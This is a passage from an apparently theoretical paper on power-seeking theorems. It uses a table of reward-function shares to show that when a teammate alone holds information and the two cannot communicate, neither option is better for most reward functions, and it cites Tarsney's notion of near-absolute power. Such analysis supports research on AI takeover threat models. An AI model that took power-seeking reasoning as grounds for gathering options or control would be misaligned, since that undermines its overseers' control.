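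Now suppose only the acting agent's teammate knows the wiring, and the two can't communicate. When an option has more than one product, the acting agent gets the one it aims for with probability 3/4 and otherwise gets one of the others, each equally likely. The next table shows, for two kinds of reward function, the share of arrangements in which the option with more products is better. In the rest, the option with fewer products is better.

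| Numbers of products | One product worth 0, the rest worth 1 | One product worth 1, the rest worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The majority reverses in every row, so in the theorem's sense, neither option in any pair is better for most reward functions. As in the coin example, a team can face this problem even when one member has the missing information.

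This example doesn't show how common unranked options are in practice. If the branches match in both structure and information, as in the three coin-naming rooms, the ranking still holds even when the information is poor. Better communication, like the lamp in the coin example, also moves a team closer to the near-absolute power that Tarsney describes.
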